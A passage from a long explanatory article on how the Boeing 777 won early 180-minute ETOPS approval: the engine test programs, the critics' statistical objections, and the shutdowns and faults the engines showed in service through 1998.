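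The commenter had a point about age. Boeing later told the FAA that nine reportable events had occurred during these parts of the flight tests across the three engine types. It attributed them to variations in manufacturing and assembly, not to wear. Boeing was asking the FAA to drop the requirement at the time, so it had a reason to favor that explanation, but the FAA agreed to drop it for later versions of the 777.

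### Pratt & Whitney's flights and the seized engine

Boeing assigned the fourth 777, WA004, to the Pratt & Whitney flights. It first flew on October 28, 1994, and Boeing had hoped to start the ETOPS program soon afterward. The 1,000 flights began on December 29, almost two months late. Flight International reported that the pace was then faster than Boeing had expected, with up to 12 flights on some days. Twelve flights in a day left an average of at most two hours for each flight and the stop after it.

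The flights began a month before the ground run ended, so Pratt & Whitney could not use the 3,000-cycle engine and instead used one that had completed 2,000 cycles on the ground. In January, Boeing reportedly planned to fit the used engine after 500 flights, but the engine was already flying by early February. According to Pratt & Whitney, it had also made about 100 flights on WA004 before the program officially began.

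A few weeks later that engine seized on the ground at Boeing's flight line, 35 cycles short of the required 500. Mechanics had drained its oil for an oil change. Normally they would then turn the engine briefly to clear the last of the oil from the bearings. According to FlightGlobal, a Boeing mechanic was believed to have run it for more than three and a half minutes, and without oil it locked up.

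Pratt & Whitney took the engine back to its plant in Hartford, Connecticut, and tore it down while FAA staff watched. The company said it was "quietly optimistic" as it waited for the FAA to decide whether the shortfall mattered. If the 100 earlier flights counted, the engine had made about 565 flights.

The seizure revealed little about the engine's design, since any jet engine will fail if run without oil. But it was awkward for Boeing, because maintenance mistakes involving oil had caused some of the worst moments of early ETOPS flying, and the program was meant to prove that Boeing's procedures would prevent such errors. Damage from the dry run would also make it hard to tell how the bearings had been wearing before.

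The FAA did not treat the seizure as a reason to withhold approval. In its 2003 review, the agency wrote that no major engine failure occurred in the 1,000-flight test of any of the three engine types, so it evidently did not count the seizure as one. It also mentioned several engine design problems that came up in other certification tests and affected how the 1,000 flights started and ran. The Board considered each of these problems before recommending approval.

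### Flying on one engine, and flying as an airline

Repeated short flights could not show that a 777 would cope with a long diversion, so Boeing flew long diversions too. According to Flight International, crews shut down one engine and continued on the other for 180 minutes, and did this eight times. Each time, the crew, the fuel system and the electrical system had to work with only one engine for as long as the approval allows.

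The tests covered two thrust settings, 77,000 and 84,000 pounds. The first approval was for the PW4077, the 77,000-pound version of the engine. Toward the end, Boeing also gathered "hot-and-high" data from airports where warm, thin air reduces engine thrust.

United's own pilots and mechanics then operated the airplane for 90 of the 1,000 flights, between cities representative of United's routes. These flights totaled about 400 hours, or almost four and a half hours each. Engineers who helped design an airplane know things that the manual leaves out. United's staff had to rely more on the manual, so they were better placed to find a confusing checklist or an instruction that did not work.

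United's flights ended on May 3, 1995. The 777 won 180-minute ETOPS approval on May 30 and carried its first paying passengers on June 7, between London and Washington. By the end of May the test airplanes had made more than 1,950 flights, about half of them for the ETOPS program, and flown over 3,670 hours.

The schedule had little slack. The ground run finished more than two months late, the flights started almost two months late, and the approval came eight days before the 777 entered service. Boeing recovered some time by flying often and running the ground and flight tests at the same time. If the Board had ordered a major redesign in April, the 777 could still have entered service, but not on the routes that ETOPS approval was meant to open.

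### Delays to the GE90

The GE90 was a newer design than Pratt & Whitney's engine and had problems earlier. The FAA certified it on February 2, 1995, less than two hours before the first flight of a GE90-powered 777. Boeing planned to deliver the airplane to British Airways in September and to receive ETOPS approval at the same time.

On May 4 an engine on the first GE90-powered 777 surged just after take-off from Boeing Field. In a surge, the flow of air through the compressor breaks down and high-pressure air can burst forward, often with a bang. The engine recovered when the crew pulled back the throttle, and they restored power and returned to land. GE suspected that something such as a bird had gone into the engine, but a camera inspection inside it found no visible damage, and GE told Norris that "we really don't have an answer yet". GE replaced the engine and took the old one apart.

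In July, during a further test delay, GE validated new spacers for the engine and shipped them to Seattle. Flight International reported that later that year Boeing had to fly 300 hours of general reliability tests, more than usual, because engine modifications meant repeating some of the basic certification work.

British Airways put the GE90-powered 777 into service in November 1995, according to GE Aerospace. The airplane had its type certificate but no ETOPS approval, so the airline had to keep it within 60 minutes of a suitable airport. This restricted the airline less than it might have, because it had said in the spring that it would not use the 777 on ETOPS routes at first.

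### What surged, and what GE changed

On December 3, 1995, British Airways' third 777, WA080, was on a test flight before delivery. The crew was flying slowly with the nose high to check the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn pilots that the wing is close to a stall. At such a high angle, air enters the engines unevenly. The right-hand GE90 surged and then recovered by itself.

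Inspectors found no significant damage to the engine's core, but the fan blades had rubbed against the strip of soft material that lines the fan case. Although this strip is designed to wear away so that the blades can turn with only a narrow gap around them, the damage was worse than Boeing expected.

By mid-December GE attributed the surge to heavy rubbing by the fan's composite blades, according to Warwick, whereas early reports had treated the rubbing as a result of the surge. GE replaced the fan and fan-case module on the affected engine. With FAA approval, it also widened the gap at the blade tips by 1.3 millimeters on the engines of that airplane and two others awaiting delivery, a small change for a fan 123 inches (just over three meters) across. Aviation Week's *GE90 INCREASED CLEARANCES* describes the change as a way to eliminate both the rubs and the surges that could follow. Boeing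 delivered all three airplanes by the end of the year.

GE may not have found the cause. It could not reproduce the rub when it ran the removed module on the ground, and it thought the event might have been unique to that module. The wider gap was a precaution that would help if rubbing was the cause.

GE had looked for this kind of trouble. Early in 1995 it flew a GE90 on its own Boeing 747 in deliberate stalls at high angles, and a GE manager reported that the 747's older engines were stalling "while the GE90 kept going". However, the engine that surged in December was a production unit on an airline's airplane. If GE was right that the module was unusual, no amount of flying with the test engines would have exposed that flaw.

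### The Board defers the GE90

The Reliability Assessment Board happened to meet two days after the surge to discuss the ETOPS plans for the GE90 and the Trent. Boeing and GE proposed a revised GE90 plan that included a new 3,000-cycle ground run, the 1,000 flights, and another review of the lessons learned so far. They hoped to begin in mid-December and win approval around mid-April 1996.

The Board deferred its decision on the plan, pending what Boeing called "a further review of all available data". Norris attributed the deferral largely to the surge, but Boeing sources also told him that the FAA had already been considering a delay until January because it had so much technical data on the GE90 to work through. The surge was therefore probably the deciding reason, but not the only one.

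The leaf seals in the GE90's high-pressure compressor became another concern in January. British Airways removed an engine from its first 777 on January 7 so engineers could inspect them. The seals were in better condition than expected, and the airline left the airplane's other engine in place. Flight International blamed the delay to the ETOPS tests on "a succession of incidents and modifications".

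The FAA eventually cleared the GE90 flights. They were to follow the teardown and inspection of a 3,000-cycle engine, according to Aviation Week's *RED LIGHT, GREEN LIGHT*. Pratt & Whitney's flights had begun while its engine was still on the test stand. The GE90 program had more time to do the tests in sequence because its airplane had already missed ETOPS approval at entry into service.

The GE90 flights started on March 30, 1996, one day after the FAA's final clearance. Flight International reported that Boeing had based the airplane at Iqaluit, on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. GE expected the flights to take about 130 days, and they took 123, ending on July 31. The airplane averaged about eight flights a day, much the same as the Pratt & Whitney airplane.

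GE said in a press release of September 2, 1996, that its engine "performed flawlessly" and that one of the two on the airplane had flown all 1,000 cycles deliberately out of balance. Grebe (2019) copied the release to a pilots' forum. The FAA stated that none of the three programs had a major engine failure, which supports GE's general claim that the engine performed well but doesn't show that it was flawless.

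GE's program manager then told Norris that there were no technical issues left, only paperwork and a meeting with the FAA. He expected approval in mid-September. The GE90 got 180-minute approval in early October 1996, FlightGlobal reported, more than a year after the original target and about 11 months after its first passenger flights.

By then, according to GE's press release, the GE90s on six 777s at British Airways and China Southern had logged more than 21,000 flight hours. That was far short of the 250,000 engine hours in the FAA's circular, but the 777's Pratt & Whitney engine, the PW4000, had none when the FAA approved it. The GE90 is therefore weaker evidence than the PW4000 that tests alone can win approval.

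### The Trent

Testing of the Rolls-Royce version was less eventful. A 777 with Trent engines first flew on May 26, 1995. A problem with part of a seal delayed the start of the 1,000 flights. Rolls-Royce decided to thicken the arm that held the seal, and the test airplane flew with a limit on its engine fan speed until the company could fit the modified part. Rolls-Royce completed its 3,000-cycle ground run while the 1,000 flights were under way.

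Rolls-Royce said it could compress the schedule and finish by mid-March 1996, but it missed that date. When the GE90 flights began at the end of that month, the Trent airplane had only just made its 500th flight. The FAA granted the Trent version 180-minute approval later in October, the same month as the GE90 version, according to Flight International.

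## Could test results stand in for a service record?

Critics had argued for years that the FAA should not accept tests in place of airline flying. The dispute reached the newspapers in April 1991, the month the FAA accepted early ETOPS as a workable idea, and it lasted until the first passengers boarded in 1995. Some critics distrusted testing in general, while others made a narrower point about statistics that the FAA agreed with.

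### Pilots, passengers and Airbus

According to DeSantis, Richard Livingston, a former FAA official who chaired the Airline Passengers Association of North America, said that "no amount of testing" could replace everyday airline use. Gary Wagner, an Air Canada pilot who had also doubted the original ETOPS rules, asked why anyone would fly a new airplane to the edge of its limits while "the paint is still wet". He preferred to keep it well within those limits until he was sure the bugs were gone.

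Neither man said which faults the tests would miss, but faults caused by maintenance mistakes or by differences between airplanes are obvious candidates. A test program uses a handful of airplanes, and the people maintaining them know that regulators are watching. An airline's mechanics work at many airports, often at night, on airplanes built at different times.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union, told the FAA in a letter in the summer of 1993 that it was "skeptical" Boeing's tests could replace passenger service. The letter called such service "the cornerstone to proving reliability" of twin-engine planes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Flying Leap*. Leo Janssens, president of the Aviation Safety Institute, told the newspaper that the FAA should keep to tradition and include a period of airline use.

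ALPA later came to accept long twin-engine flights. Reich (2003), the United pilot who had called early ETOPS a marketing ploy in 1991, told union members that ETOPS flights had "proven to be safe and reliable". He based this on 18 years of airline flying, the kind of evidence ALPA had asked for in 1993, and did not say whether the 777's tests had been an adequate substitute.

Airbus also objected, and it stood to lose money because early approval would end the head start that its four-engine A340 had on Pacific routes. The Los Angeles Times put the cost of a 777 at roughly $130 million. If Boeing sold 50 of them two years sooner, those sales would be worth about $6.5 billion, and Airbus or McDonnell Douglas would lose business. Paul Clark, a marketing manager at Airbus, said Airbus still wanted "a certain amount of service experience" for new airplanes. In a report, Airbus warned that if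 the tests missed something, "then it is the airlines who will find them".

Airbus also sold twin-engine jets, so a crash on a long diversion would have hurt it as well. DeSantis quotes a trade journal's report that Airbus feared "one or two dramas" could turn the press and public against ETOPS. He dates the article to April 1988, before Boeing had decided to seek early approval, so the fear must have been about three-hour diversions in general.

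Boeing had just as much reason to argue the other way. It was spending an estimated $4 billion or more to develop the 777, and early approval would bring in orders sooner. So the companies' motives don't show who was right. Airbus's warning is true of any test program, since customers will find whatever faults the testers miss. The important question was how many faults the tests would miss and how serious they would be.

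### Boeing's answer

Boeing managers Chester Ekstrand and Lars Andersen, who was responsible for the 777's ETOPS program and certification, replied to the critics in The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993). They wrote that no twin-engine jetliner had ever had an accident because one engine shut down and the other then failed. The 767 had made more than 312,000 flights, and only 15 had involved an engine shutdown during the ETOPS portion, all of which ended safely.

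That works out to one such shutdown in about 20,000 flights, which is good evidence that ETOPS was safe as airlines then practiced it. But the 767s had earned their approval through airline service, the step Boeing wanted to skip, so their record couldn't show how an airplane approved without that service would perform.

Andersen and Ekstrand also pointed to the amount of testing, which they said was more than any airliner had undergone before its first delivery. Three 777s would each make 1,000 flights, "the equivalent of a full year of airline service", and airline crews would fly 270 of the 3,000. But each airplane would have a different make of engine, so the Pratt & Whitney engine, for example, would get only 1,000 flights. The Los Angeles Times reported the plan as 1,000 hours for each airplane, also "about the same as a year". At 4,200 hours a year, 1,000 hours is only about three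 months.

Boeing's tests did produce one kind of evidence, flying time in diversions, faster than airlines could. The Pratt & Whitney 777 flew a total of 24 hours in its eight long diversions on one engine. According to DeSantis, that equaled all the diversion time the 767 had accumulated in its first five years of ETOPS. Airlines try hard to avoid diversions, so years of service provide little information about them, while a test crew can deliberately shut down an engine.

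### How much 6,000 engine hours can prove

One of the seven commenters on the FAA's 1993 proposal said that ETOPS required reliability too high for a test program to demonstrate with enough statistical confidence, though the commenter did not oppose early approval outright. The commenter also noted that the special conditions left out the numerical shutdown limits in the FAA's circular, and wanted them restored, with "a rational method" for showing that the 777 met them.

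Suppose an engine shuts down at random at a rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a shutdown is e^(−rT). If testers see no shutdowns in T hours, the 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which they would have had only a 5% chance of seeing none. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that bound is about 3/T.

DeSantis reports that by the spring of 1995 the 777 test airplanes had flown more than 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine hours. Even if no engine had an unplanned shutdown in that time, the upper bound on the shutdown rate would be 3/6,000, or 0.5 per 1,000 engine hours, which is 25 times the 0.02 limit for 180-minute approval. To bring the bound down to 0.02, Boeing would have needed about 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown.

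| Hours with no shutdown | Engine hours | Highest plausible rate per 1,000 hours | Compared with the 0.02 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 777 test flights by spring 1995 | 6,000 | 0.5 | 25 times |
| European condition for a derivative engine | 20,000 | 0.15 | 7.5 times |
| Test flights plus the 3,000-cycle ground run, counted as 8.4-hour flights | 31,200 | 0.1 | about 5 times |
| European condition for a new engine | 50,000 | 0.06 | 3 times |
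| Hours needed to demonstrate 0.02 | 150,000 | 0.02 | equal |
| The FAA's usual service requirement | 250,000 | 0.012 | 0.6 times |

The first row overstates the test evidence, because some of the 6,000 hours were on GE90 engines. The third row overstates it more, because it counts the ground run as long cruises that the engine never flew. Even so, the tests fell well short of the limit. The test airplanes flew about 3,670 hours in roughly their first year, and at that pace they would have taken 20 years to reach 150,000 engine hours. Eighteen airliners flying 4,200 hours each would reach that total in one year.

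A clean test record doesn't separate good engines from bad ones very well either. If the FAA had required 6,000 hours without a shutdown, it would have rejected about 11% of engines that exactly met the limit and accepted about 55% of engines with a shutdown rate five times higher. A single shutdown in those hours would give a measured rate of 0.17 per 1,000 hours, more than eight times the limit, even for an engine that met it.

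The FAA agreed with the commenter on the statistics. It said the tests would not produce a sample for calculating a failure rate with much confidence, and it doubted that a rational method for doing so existed, so it left out the numerical limit. Another commenter worried that readers would take 1,000 flights as a statistical demonstration, and asked the FAA to state in the conditions that the tests did not directly measure reliability. The FAA agreed with the point but thought the statement unnecessary.

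The usual period in service didn't strictly prove that an engine met the limit either. A fleet with exactly five shutdowns in 250,000 engine hours would pass with a measured rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but its 95% upper bound would be about 0.042. That is close to the rate at which a three-hour diversion would just meet the FAA's target for losing both engines. The service record could therefore leave some doubt about whether an engine met the limit, but it ruled out an engine ten times worse, which the 6,000 test hours couldn't do.

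DeSantis writes that Boeing devised the 3,000-cycle run to simulate an engine acquiring a quarter of a million hours. No single engine could do that in 3,000 flights, since each flight would have to last 83 hours. The run reproduced the age of the most heavily used engine in a fleet with that much experience, but not the experience of the dozens of other engines in the fleet.

### Do engines reveal their faults early?

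If shutdowns were purely a matter of chance, only accumulated hours could reveal their rate. The FAA answered this statistical objection by saying that random failures had not contributed much to unreliability. Components had generally done better in service than their designers predicted. When one did worse, the cause was usually a basic fault in its design or manufacture that enough testing could have found.

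A design fault is present in every engine of its type, so running one engine long enough may reveal it. On the airplanes the FAA had evaluated under the circular, 99% of the problems that led to in-flight shutdowns had occurred within 3,000 cycles. The FAA concluded from this that the 777's tests would reveal "virtually all potential causes" of shutdowns.

DeSantis cites an August 1990 Aviation Week article saying that 97% of propulsion problems occur within 3,000 cycles. That leaves 3% for later, compared with 1% in the FAA's figure. The two figures may cover different sets of problems, because the FAA counted only those that had led to shutdowns.

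The FAA also didn't say how many engines had gone far beyond 3,000 cycles. ETOPS flights had begun only in 1985, and a twin flying seven-hour routes needs about five years to make 3,000 flights. If few engines had gone far beyond that number, few late problems could have appeared, and the 99% figure would be high partly because the fleet was young. Airplanes on shorter routes would have reached 3,000 flights much sooner, so the fleet's age probably explains only part of the figure.

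A more serious weakness is that the 99% describes when problems occur across a whole fleet, not the chance that one engine will have them. Suppose a flaw stops one engine in 20 at some point in its first 3,000 flights. With flights of 8.4 hours, that flaw alone adds about 0.002 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, a tenth of the limit. A design with 20 such flaws would have twice the permitted shutdown rate, even though all its problems would appear within 3,000 flights. A single test engine would still have more than a one-in-three chance of completing 3,000 cycles without a shutdown.

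The best reply is that the engineers were also looking for flaws that hadn't yet caused a shutdown. They ran the engine with extra vibration and simulated long diversions, then took it apart. A flaw that stops one engine in 20 may leave a crack or a worn seal in many more, where an inspector can find it. In its 2003 review in the Federal Register, the FAA concluded that a more thorough teardown of the 3,000-cycle engines could have revealed most of the causes of the 777's early engine failures. So the test could expose most of those causes, as the FAA had argued, provided that inspectors recognized the signs.

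Manufacturing faults are harder to catch this way because they vary from one engine or airplane to the next, and a test engine may not have them. In 2003 the FAA agreed that spreading the flights over several airplanes shows this variation better, and it allowed Boeing to do so for later 777s.

Another commenter pointed out that 1,000 short flights would reveal little about hours of cruising in extreme cold, and wanted at least 50 of them (5%) to match the altitude and length of real ETOPS flights. The FAA agreed that Boeing needed to make such flights but wouldn't fix a number. It wanted to base the mix on the conditions in which problems had occurred on airplanes that already had 180-minute approval, plus whatever was needed to check that an airline could operate the airplane. That was sensible, though it made the program best at finding the kinds of problems that earlier twins had already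 had.

The FAA also argued that, in earlier programs, airplanes with fewer design problems during certification had generally been more reliable in service, but it gave no figures. When a test program finds few problems, the engine may be good or the tests may have been easy.

### The A320

The commenter who raised the statistical objection also disputed the FAA's claim that several recent twins had been reliable enough for ETOPS from their first day. The commenter said that only airplanes closely resembling earlier designs had done this, and that no completely new airplane with a completely new engine ever had.

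The FAA replied with the example of the Airbus A320, which it called the only completely new twin certified since 1985 that was flying ETOPS at the time. The A320 at first seems to support the commenter. Four months after it entered service, its CFM56-5 engines had a shutdown rate of 0.14 per 1,000 engine hours, seven times the limit of 0.02. The rate didn't fall to the limit until 16 months after entry.

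But the engines had shut down in flight only twice in the first two years. The shutdown rate is the number of shutdowns in the past 12 months divided by the engine hours flown in that time. A new fleet has flown few hours, so one shutdown produces a very high rate, and it counts for a year. A rate of 0.14 from a single shutdown implies about 7,100 engine hours, which a few airplanes could fly in four months. By the time that shutdown no longer counted, the fleet had flown enough hours to put the rate below 0.02, where it stayed.

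The FAA was right that the early figure meant little. With one shutdown in 7,100 hours, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.004 to 0.8 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, so the engine could have been excellent or terrible. The FAA concluded that the A320 had been reliable enough when it was certified, without the special program Boeing would have to complete.

One shutdown in 7,100 hours is weak evidence that an engine is unreliable, and by the same arithmetic, no shutdowns in 6,000 hours is weak evidence that it is reliable. The FAA learned that the A320 had been reliable from the start by watching airlines fly it for two years. The A320's record shows that an engine can be ready for ETOPS when it enters service, but not that a regulator can tell beforehand which engines are ready.

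The A320 didn't quite meet the commenter's challenge, either. The commenter had asked for a new airplane with a new engine and had said that close relatives of older designs could do well. The A320 was new, but its CFM56-5 was a later version of an engine that airlines had been flying on other airplanes since the early 1980s.

### "New" and "derivative" engines

The test hours alone proved so little that the case for the 777 had to rest partly on what engineers already knew about similar engines. It therefore mattered whether an engine was new or derivative. A derivative engine keeps much of the design of a model already in service, so a clean test helps to confirm what engineers expect from that model's history. The case for a new engine depends more on the test itself.

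The FAA refused to distinguish between new and derivative engines, partly because the industry couldn't agree on where to draw the line. The commenter who had criticized the use of past experience proposed a method that avoided classifying whole engines. Boeing would show that past experience applied to each system, subsystem or component of the new design, and would run comparison tests where the old and new designs differed significantly. For example, an engine with an old compressor and a new fan would get credit for the compressor and extra tests for the fan. The FAA replied that its conditions in effect already required this.

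Another argument supports the FAA's position, though the agency didn't make it. If a derivative engine needed 30,000 fewer hours than a new one, every manufacturer would have a reason to call its engine derivative, and regulators would spend time arguing about labels. Applying the same tests to every engine avoids that, but it leaves more doubt about unfamiliar engines than about familiar ones.

The 777 program gave some support to those who wanted to distinguish derivative engines from new ones. Pratt & Whitney's derivative engine won approval on schedule, and the newer GE90 did not. But the Trent, also a derivative, won approval no sooner than the GE90, and three engines are too few to settle the question.

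### What Europe and United decided

Of the two commenters who opposed 180-minute approval at entry into service, one said the simulated experience had to be a suitable substitute for real service experience but set no number of hours. The other wanted 120-minute approval at first, then 180 minutes after 20,000 or 50,000 engine hours of service, depending on the engine. The FAA rejected both positions, saying it had already accounted for the limits of each of its five elements.

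The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) chose the second commenter's terms. In their Seattle Times article, the two Boeing managers wrote that the JAA's requirements were almost identical to the FAA's. Europe and the United States therefore asked for nearly the same tests but disagreed about how far from an airport a 777 that passed them should be allowed to fly.

Neither the tests nor the European hours could prove statistically that the engines met the shutdown limit. An engine type could complete 50,000 hours without a shutdown and still have a true rate three times the limit. The European hours were also few by the old standard. Ten 777s flying 4,200 hours each a year would accumulate 20,000 engine hours in about three months and 50,000 in about seven. But the hours would come from many engines maintained by ordinary mechanics, and the airplanes would stay within two hours of an airport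 until the hours were complete. If the tests had missed a common fault, it would probably appear during this period, when any diversion would be shorter.

Andersen and Ekstrand played down the effect of the European decision. They said only one heavily traveled route, between the US mainland and Hawaii, needed 180 minutes. Airlines could fly the vast majority of the others within 120 minutes, though often less directly. This reassured customers but weakened the case for urgency. If 120 minutes was enough for almost every busy route, critics could ask why Boeing needed the extra hour before the airplane had any service record.

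Boeing could have answered that the extra hour also gives pilots a wider choice of airports. DeSantis explains that a North Atlantic flight under the 120-minute rule needs three airports. If bad weather closes Keflavik in Iceland or Sondre Stromfjord in Greenland, the airplane has to take a longer route farther south. Under a 180-minute limit, the crew can skip a nearer airport with poor weather and land more safely at a more distant one. So the longer limit could improve safety, provided the remaining engine kept running.

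The JAA's decision made little immediate difference. In May 1995 Norris reported that the JAA's ETOPS committee would not meet again until October, and British Airways had already decided not to fly the 777 on ETOPS routes at first. At the end of the month the JAA was still set to grant only 120 minutes, according to Flight International. The GE90's tests then took so long that the engine built up an airline record anyway. If the 21,000 flight hours GE reported in September 1996 were airplane hours, they came to more than 42,000 engine hours, not far short of the 50,000 the Europeans wanted.

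United was the only airline that could have used 180 minutes with an engine that had never been used in passenger service. Its concession to ALPA, a 120-minute limit for the first few months, was voluntary, according to DeSantis. Under that limit, United could still fly the 777's first route, between London and Washington.

The engine for which the JAA wanted 20,000 hours was Pratt & Whitney's, and ten airplanes would take about three months to fly that many. United received its first 777 only in May and would have needed longer. United's few months at 120 minutes were therefore a milder version of the European condition, and United could end them whenever it and its pilots agreed.

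## What went wrong after the 777 entered service?

A 777 crew first shut down an engine in flight in August 1996, 14 months after United's first passenger flight. By the end of 1998 crews had shut down engines of all three makes, and airlines had found other faults that could have caused more shutdowns. The FAA reviewed this record when Boeing asked it to change the test requirements for later versions of the airplane, and published its findings in the Federal Register in October 2003.

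### Shutdown rates

All three engine types got through at least their first year in service without a shutdown, and each reached its peak 12-month rate later.

| Engine | First passengers | First in-flight shutdown | Peak rate per 1,000 engine hours | Shutdowns in the 12 months to the peak | Engine hours implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | June 1995 | August 1996 | 0.018 (October 1996) | 2 | 111,000 |
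| Rolls-Royce Trent 800 | 1996 | May or September 1997 | 0.016 (December 1997) | 1 or 2 | 62,500 or 125,000 |
| General Electric GE90 | November 1995 | November 1997 | 0.021 (July 1998) | 4 | 190,000 |

The last column is the number of shutdowns divided by the peak rate. The Trent's count is uncertain. The FAA labeled only one Trent event in that period, in September 1997, an in-flight shutdown, but it also described an engine that a crew shut down on take-off in May.

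The FAA wrote that the rates "stayed within the allowable" limit for 180-minute ETOPS, which is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. But by its own figures, the GE90's rate was 0.021 for one month. The FAA may have rounded. The limit allows 3.8 shutdowns in 190,000 engine hours, and the GE90 had only slightly more, at four. With three, its rate would have been 0.016, the same as the Trent's.

Such small counts also make the clean first years less impressive. United's fleet grew from one 777 to 12 in its first year, and each airplane flew an average of 10.5 hours a day, according to Norris and Kingsley-Jones. If the fleet averaged eight airplanes, its engines ran for about 61,000 hours in total. Engines with a shutdown rate exactly at the 0.02 limit would have had roughly a 30% chance of running that long without a shutdown.

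GE Aerospace's *GE90 Demonstrates Reliable Performance in First 20 Months of Revenue Service* (1997) made a similar claim, reporting no shutdowns in more than 30,000 flight hours, or about 60,000 engine hours. Between November 1997 and November 1998, crews shut down five GE90s.

The three peak periods together are better evidence. They contain seven or eight shutdowns, and either count gives a combined rate of about 0.019 per 1,000 engine hours. These were each engine's worst 12 months, so the usual rate was probably lower. The engines therefore did about as well as the FAA had hoped, but the roughly 6,000 engine hours of test flying could have ruled out only rates above 0.5.

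### Where the faults came from

The FAA's review lists 24 events that Boeing reported under the tracking rules between October 1995 and November 1998. The FAA labeled eight of them in-flight shutdowns. In most of the others, the crew diverted, turned back or abandoned a take-off, or mechanics found the fault on the ground. Fourteen of the 24 involved a loss of oil or oil pressure, and in two more a failed bearing set off an oil warning.

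The FAA did not sort the events by cause, and some of its descriptions are only a line long. The sorting below counts a fault as a design fault if it recurred or if the manufacturer replaced the part across the fleet.

| Cause | Events | Examples | What was supposed to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | Cracked housings on the Trent, a GE90 gearbox bearing | The 3,000-cycle run and the teardown inspection |
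| Manufacturing | 1 | A cracked weld on one Trent fuel nozzle | Factory checks, or the tests if the test engine had the same flaw |
| Design or manufacturing | 4 | A failed main bearing, a compressor failure, a sticking fuel valve | The same tests and checks |
| Maintenance or assembly | 6 | A shipping cap left in an oil line, over-tightened bolts | Test runs maintained from the airlines' manuals |
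| Damage from outside | 1 | A compressor blade that a foreign object had hit | Inspection in service |
| Not stated | 6 | Surges, high vibration | Unclear |

Maintenance errors account for a quarter of the events but half of the eight shutdowns. They caused both shutdowns of Pratt & Whitney engines, which seem to have begun with an attempt to fix a different problem.

On October 1, 1995, a 777 diverted after its oil gauge fell to zero. The FAA linked this to a problem with one of the engine's oil lines, and Norris and Kingsley-Jones report that Pratt & Whitney had early trouble with cracked oil lines. A fleet-wide upgrade followed. In August 1996 a crew shut down an engine because of low oil pressure, and mechanics found a plastic shipping cap left in the new line during installation. Six weeks later another crew shut down an engine after a main oil line came loose, which the FAA described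 as a repeat of the shipping-cap problem.

Boeing's test program had included airline mechanics working from the published manuals, partly to find instructions that would lead to errors like this. But the upgrade came after the tests had ended, so they could not have included it. Something similar may have happened with the Trent. Norris and Kingsley-Jones mention an early problem with a cracked radial drive shaft on Thai Airways' airplanes. In July 1997 a Trent-powered 777 diverted because mechanics had installed a seal incorrectly while replacing a radial drive shaft.

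The GE90's troubles were more often in the engine itself. On February 21, 1997, a routine inspection found metal in the chip detectors of two engines, according to FlightGlobal's *BA suspends 777IGW ETOPS operations*. These magnetic plugs collect metal particles from the oil, and such particles usually mean a part is breaking up. Three days later, a British Airways flight to Boston returned to London. The FAA's table lists an event that day in which the crew lost a backup generator and then got an oil-filter warning. A bearing had failed where the generator attaches to the engine's gearbox.

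British Airways suspended ETOPS flights with its three 777-200IGWs, a heavier version that had entered service that month. Aviation Week's *GE Working On New GE90 Gearbox Bearings For 777IGW* reports that GE would fit the three airplanes with the original 777-200's gearbox and generator arrangement for about a month while it worked on new bearings. The fault was therefore probably in something that GE or Boeing had changed since the original tests. The FAA had not required either company to repeat the 3,000 cycles or the 1,000 flights for higher-thrust versions of the same engines, and the companies had instead run smaller tests of the changes.

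The FAA's 24 events do not include every problem. In January 1997, camera inspections found compressor damage in five GE90s, Flight International reported. Pieces of a manifold had come loose and passed through the compressor. British Airways grounded two of its four 777s. GE had been building new engines with a stronger manifold since late 1996 and planned to fit it to the older ones.

Some events had more than one cause. In June 1998 a crew shut down a GE90 after two of the four bolts on an oil-filter cover came loose because their threaded inserts had pulled out of the casting. A month later another crew shut down a GE90 after a mechanic over-tightened the bolts on the same kind of cover and stripped the threads. The June failure had already shown that the cover's attachment was weak.

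### The teardown reports

For the first two years after each approval, the FAA worried that these faults meant its process had failed. Some had nearly caused shutdowns. In October 1996 mechanics found fuel leaking from a cracked weld on a Trent only because they were investigating an oil leak on the same engine.

The FAA observed that the shutdown rates would have been "significantly higher" if every event in its table had ended in a shutdown. A rough calculation supports this. In the 12 months to each engine's peak rate, the Pratt & Whitney engine had five events, which would have made its rate 0.045. The GE90 had six, for a rate of 0.03, and the Trent had five, for a rate of at least 0.04. All three rates would have exceeded the 180-minute limit.

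These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because they count faults that appeared before the airplane left the ground, but they leave out the damaged GE90 compressors. The FAA thought Boeing, the engine makers and regulators had prevented the worse outcome by fixing each problem before it recurred often.

When the FAA reviewed the records of the 3,000-cycle runs, it found that the teardown reports for all three engines had noted conditions in certain parts that later led to shutdowns or diversions in service. Because the inspectors had called these conditions "minor deviations from normal", nobody had to investigate how they might develop before the FAA approved the airplane. The FAA therefore concluded that a more thorough teardown could have revealed most of the early failures.

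The age of the engines makes this plausible. A 777 flying seven-hour routes makes about 600 flights a year, so the first 777s on such routes had made about 2,000 flights by the end of 1998. The test engines had run for 3,000 cycles, so they would have had at least as much of the wear that builds up with each flight.

The FAA did not name the parts, however, or say how many other minor deviations the inspectors had recorded. Pratt & Whitney had run its engine at twice the vibration expected in service, so the engine must have finished the test with many worn parts. It is easier to tell which wear mattered after some of it has stopped an engine. If the reports listed a hundred minor deviations and ten later caused trouble, the inspectors would have had to investigate all hundred to catch the ten.

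Even so, the FAA's criticism is sound. The engineers had the parts in front of them, and following up a crack or a worn seal costs much less than a redesign after the airplane has entered service. The 3,000-cycle run wore the engine as intended, but people misjudged the results. A better teardown could not have prevented the maintenance errors, such as the one involving the shipping cap.

The difference between recording a fault and reporting it also weakens an argument Boeing made to the FAA in 2003. Boeing said that the inspections after the flight tests with heavily used engines had produced no reports in the problem-tracking system, and took this as a sign that there had been nothing significant to find. But inspectors have no reason to report a condition they consider minor.

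The same kind of misjudgment happened in service. On May 20, 1997, an inspector noted damage to a compressor blade in a Trent engine. Four days later the engine surged at high power, and the crew shut it down on take-off. The failure was consistent with the damage the inspector had seen.

### Delays and cancellations

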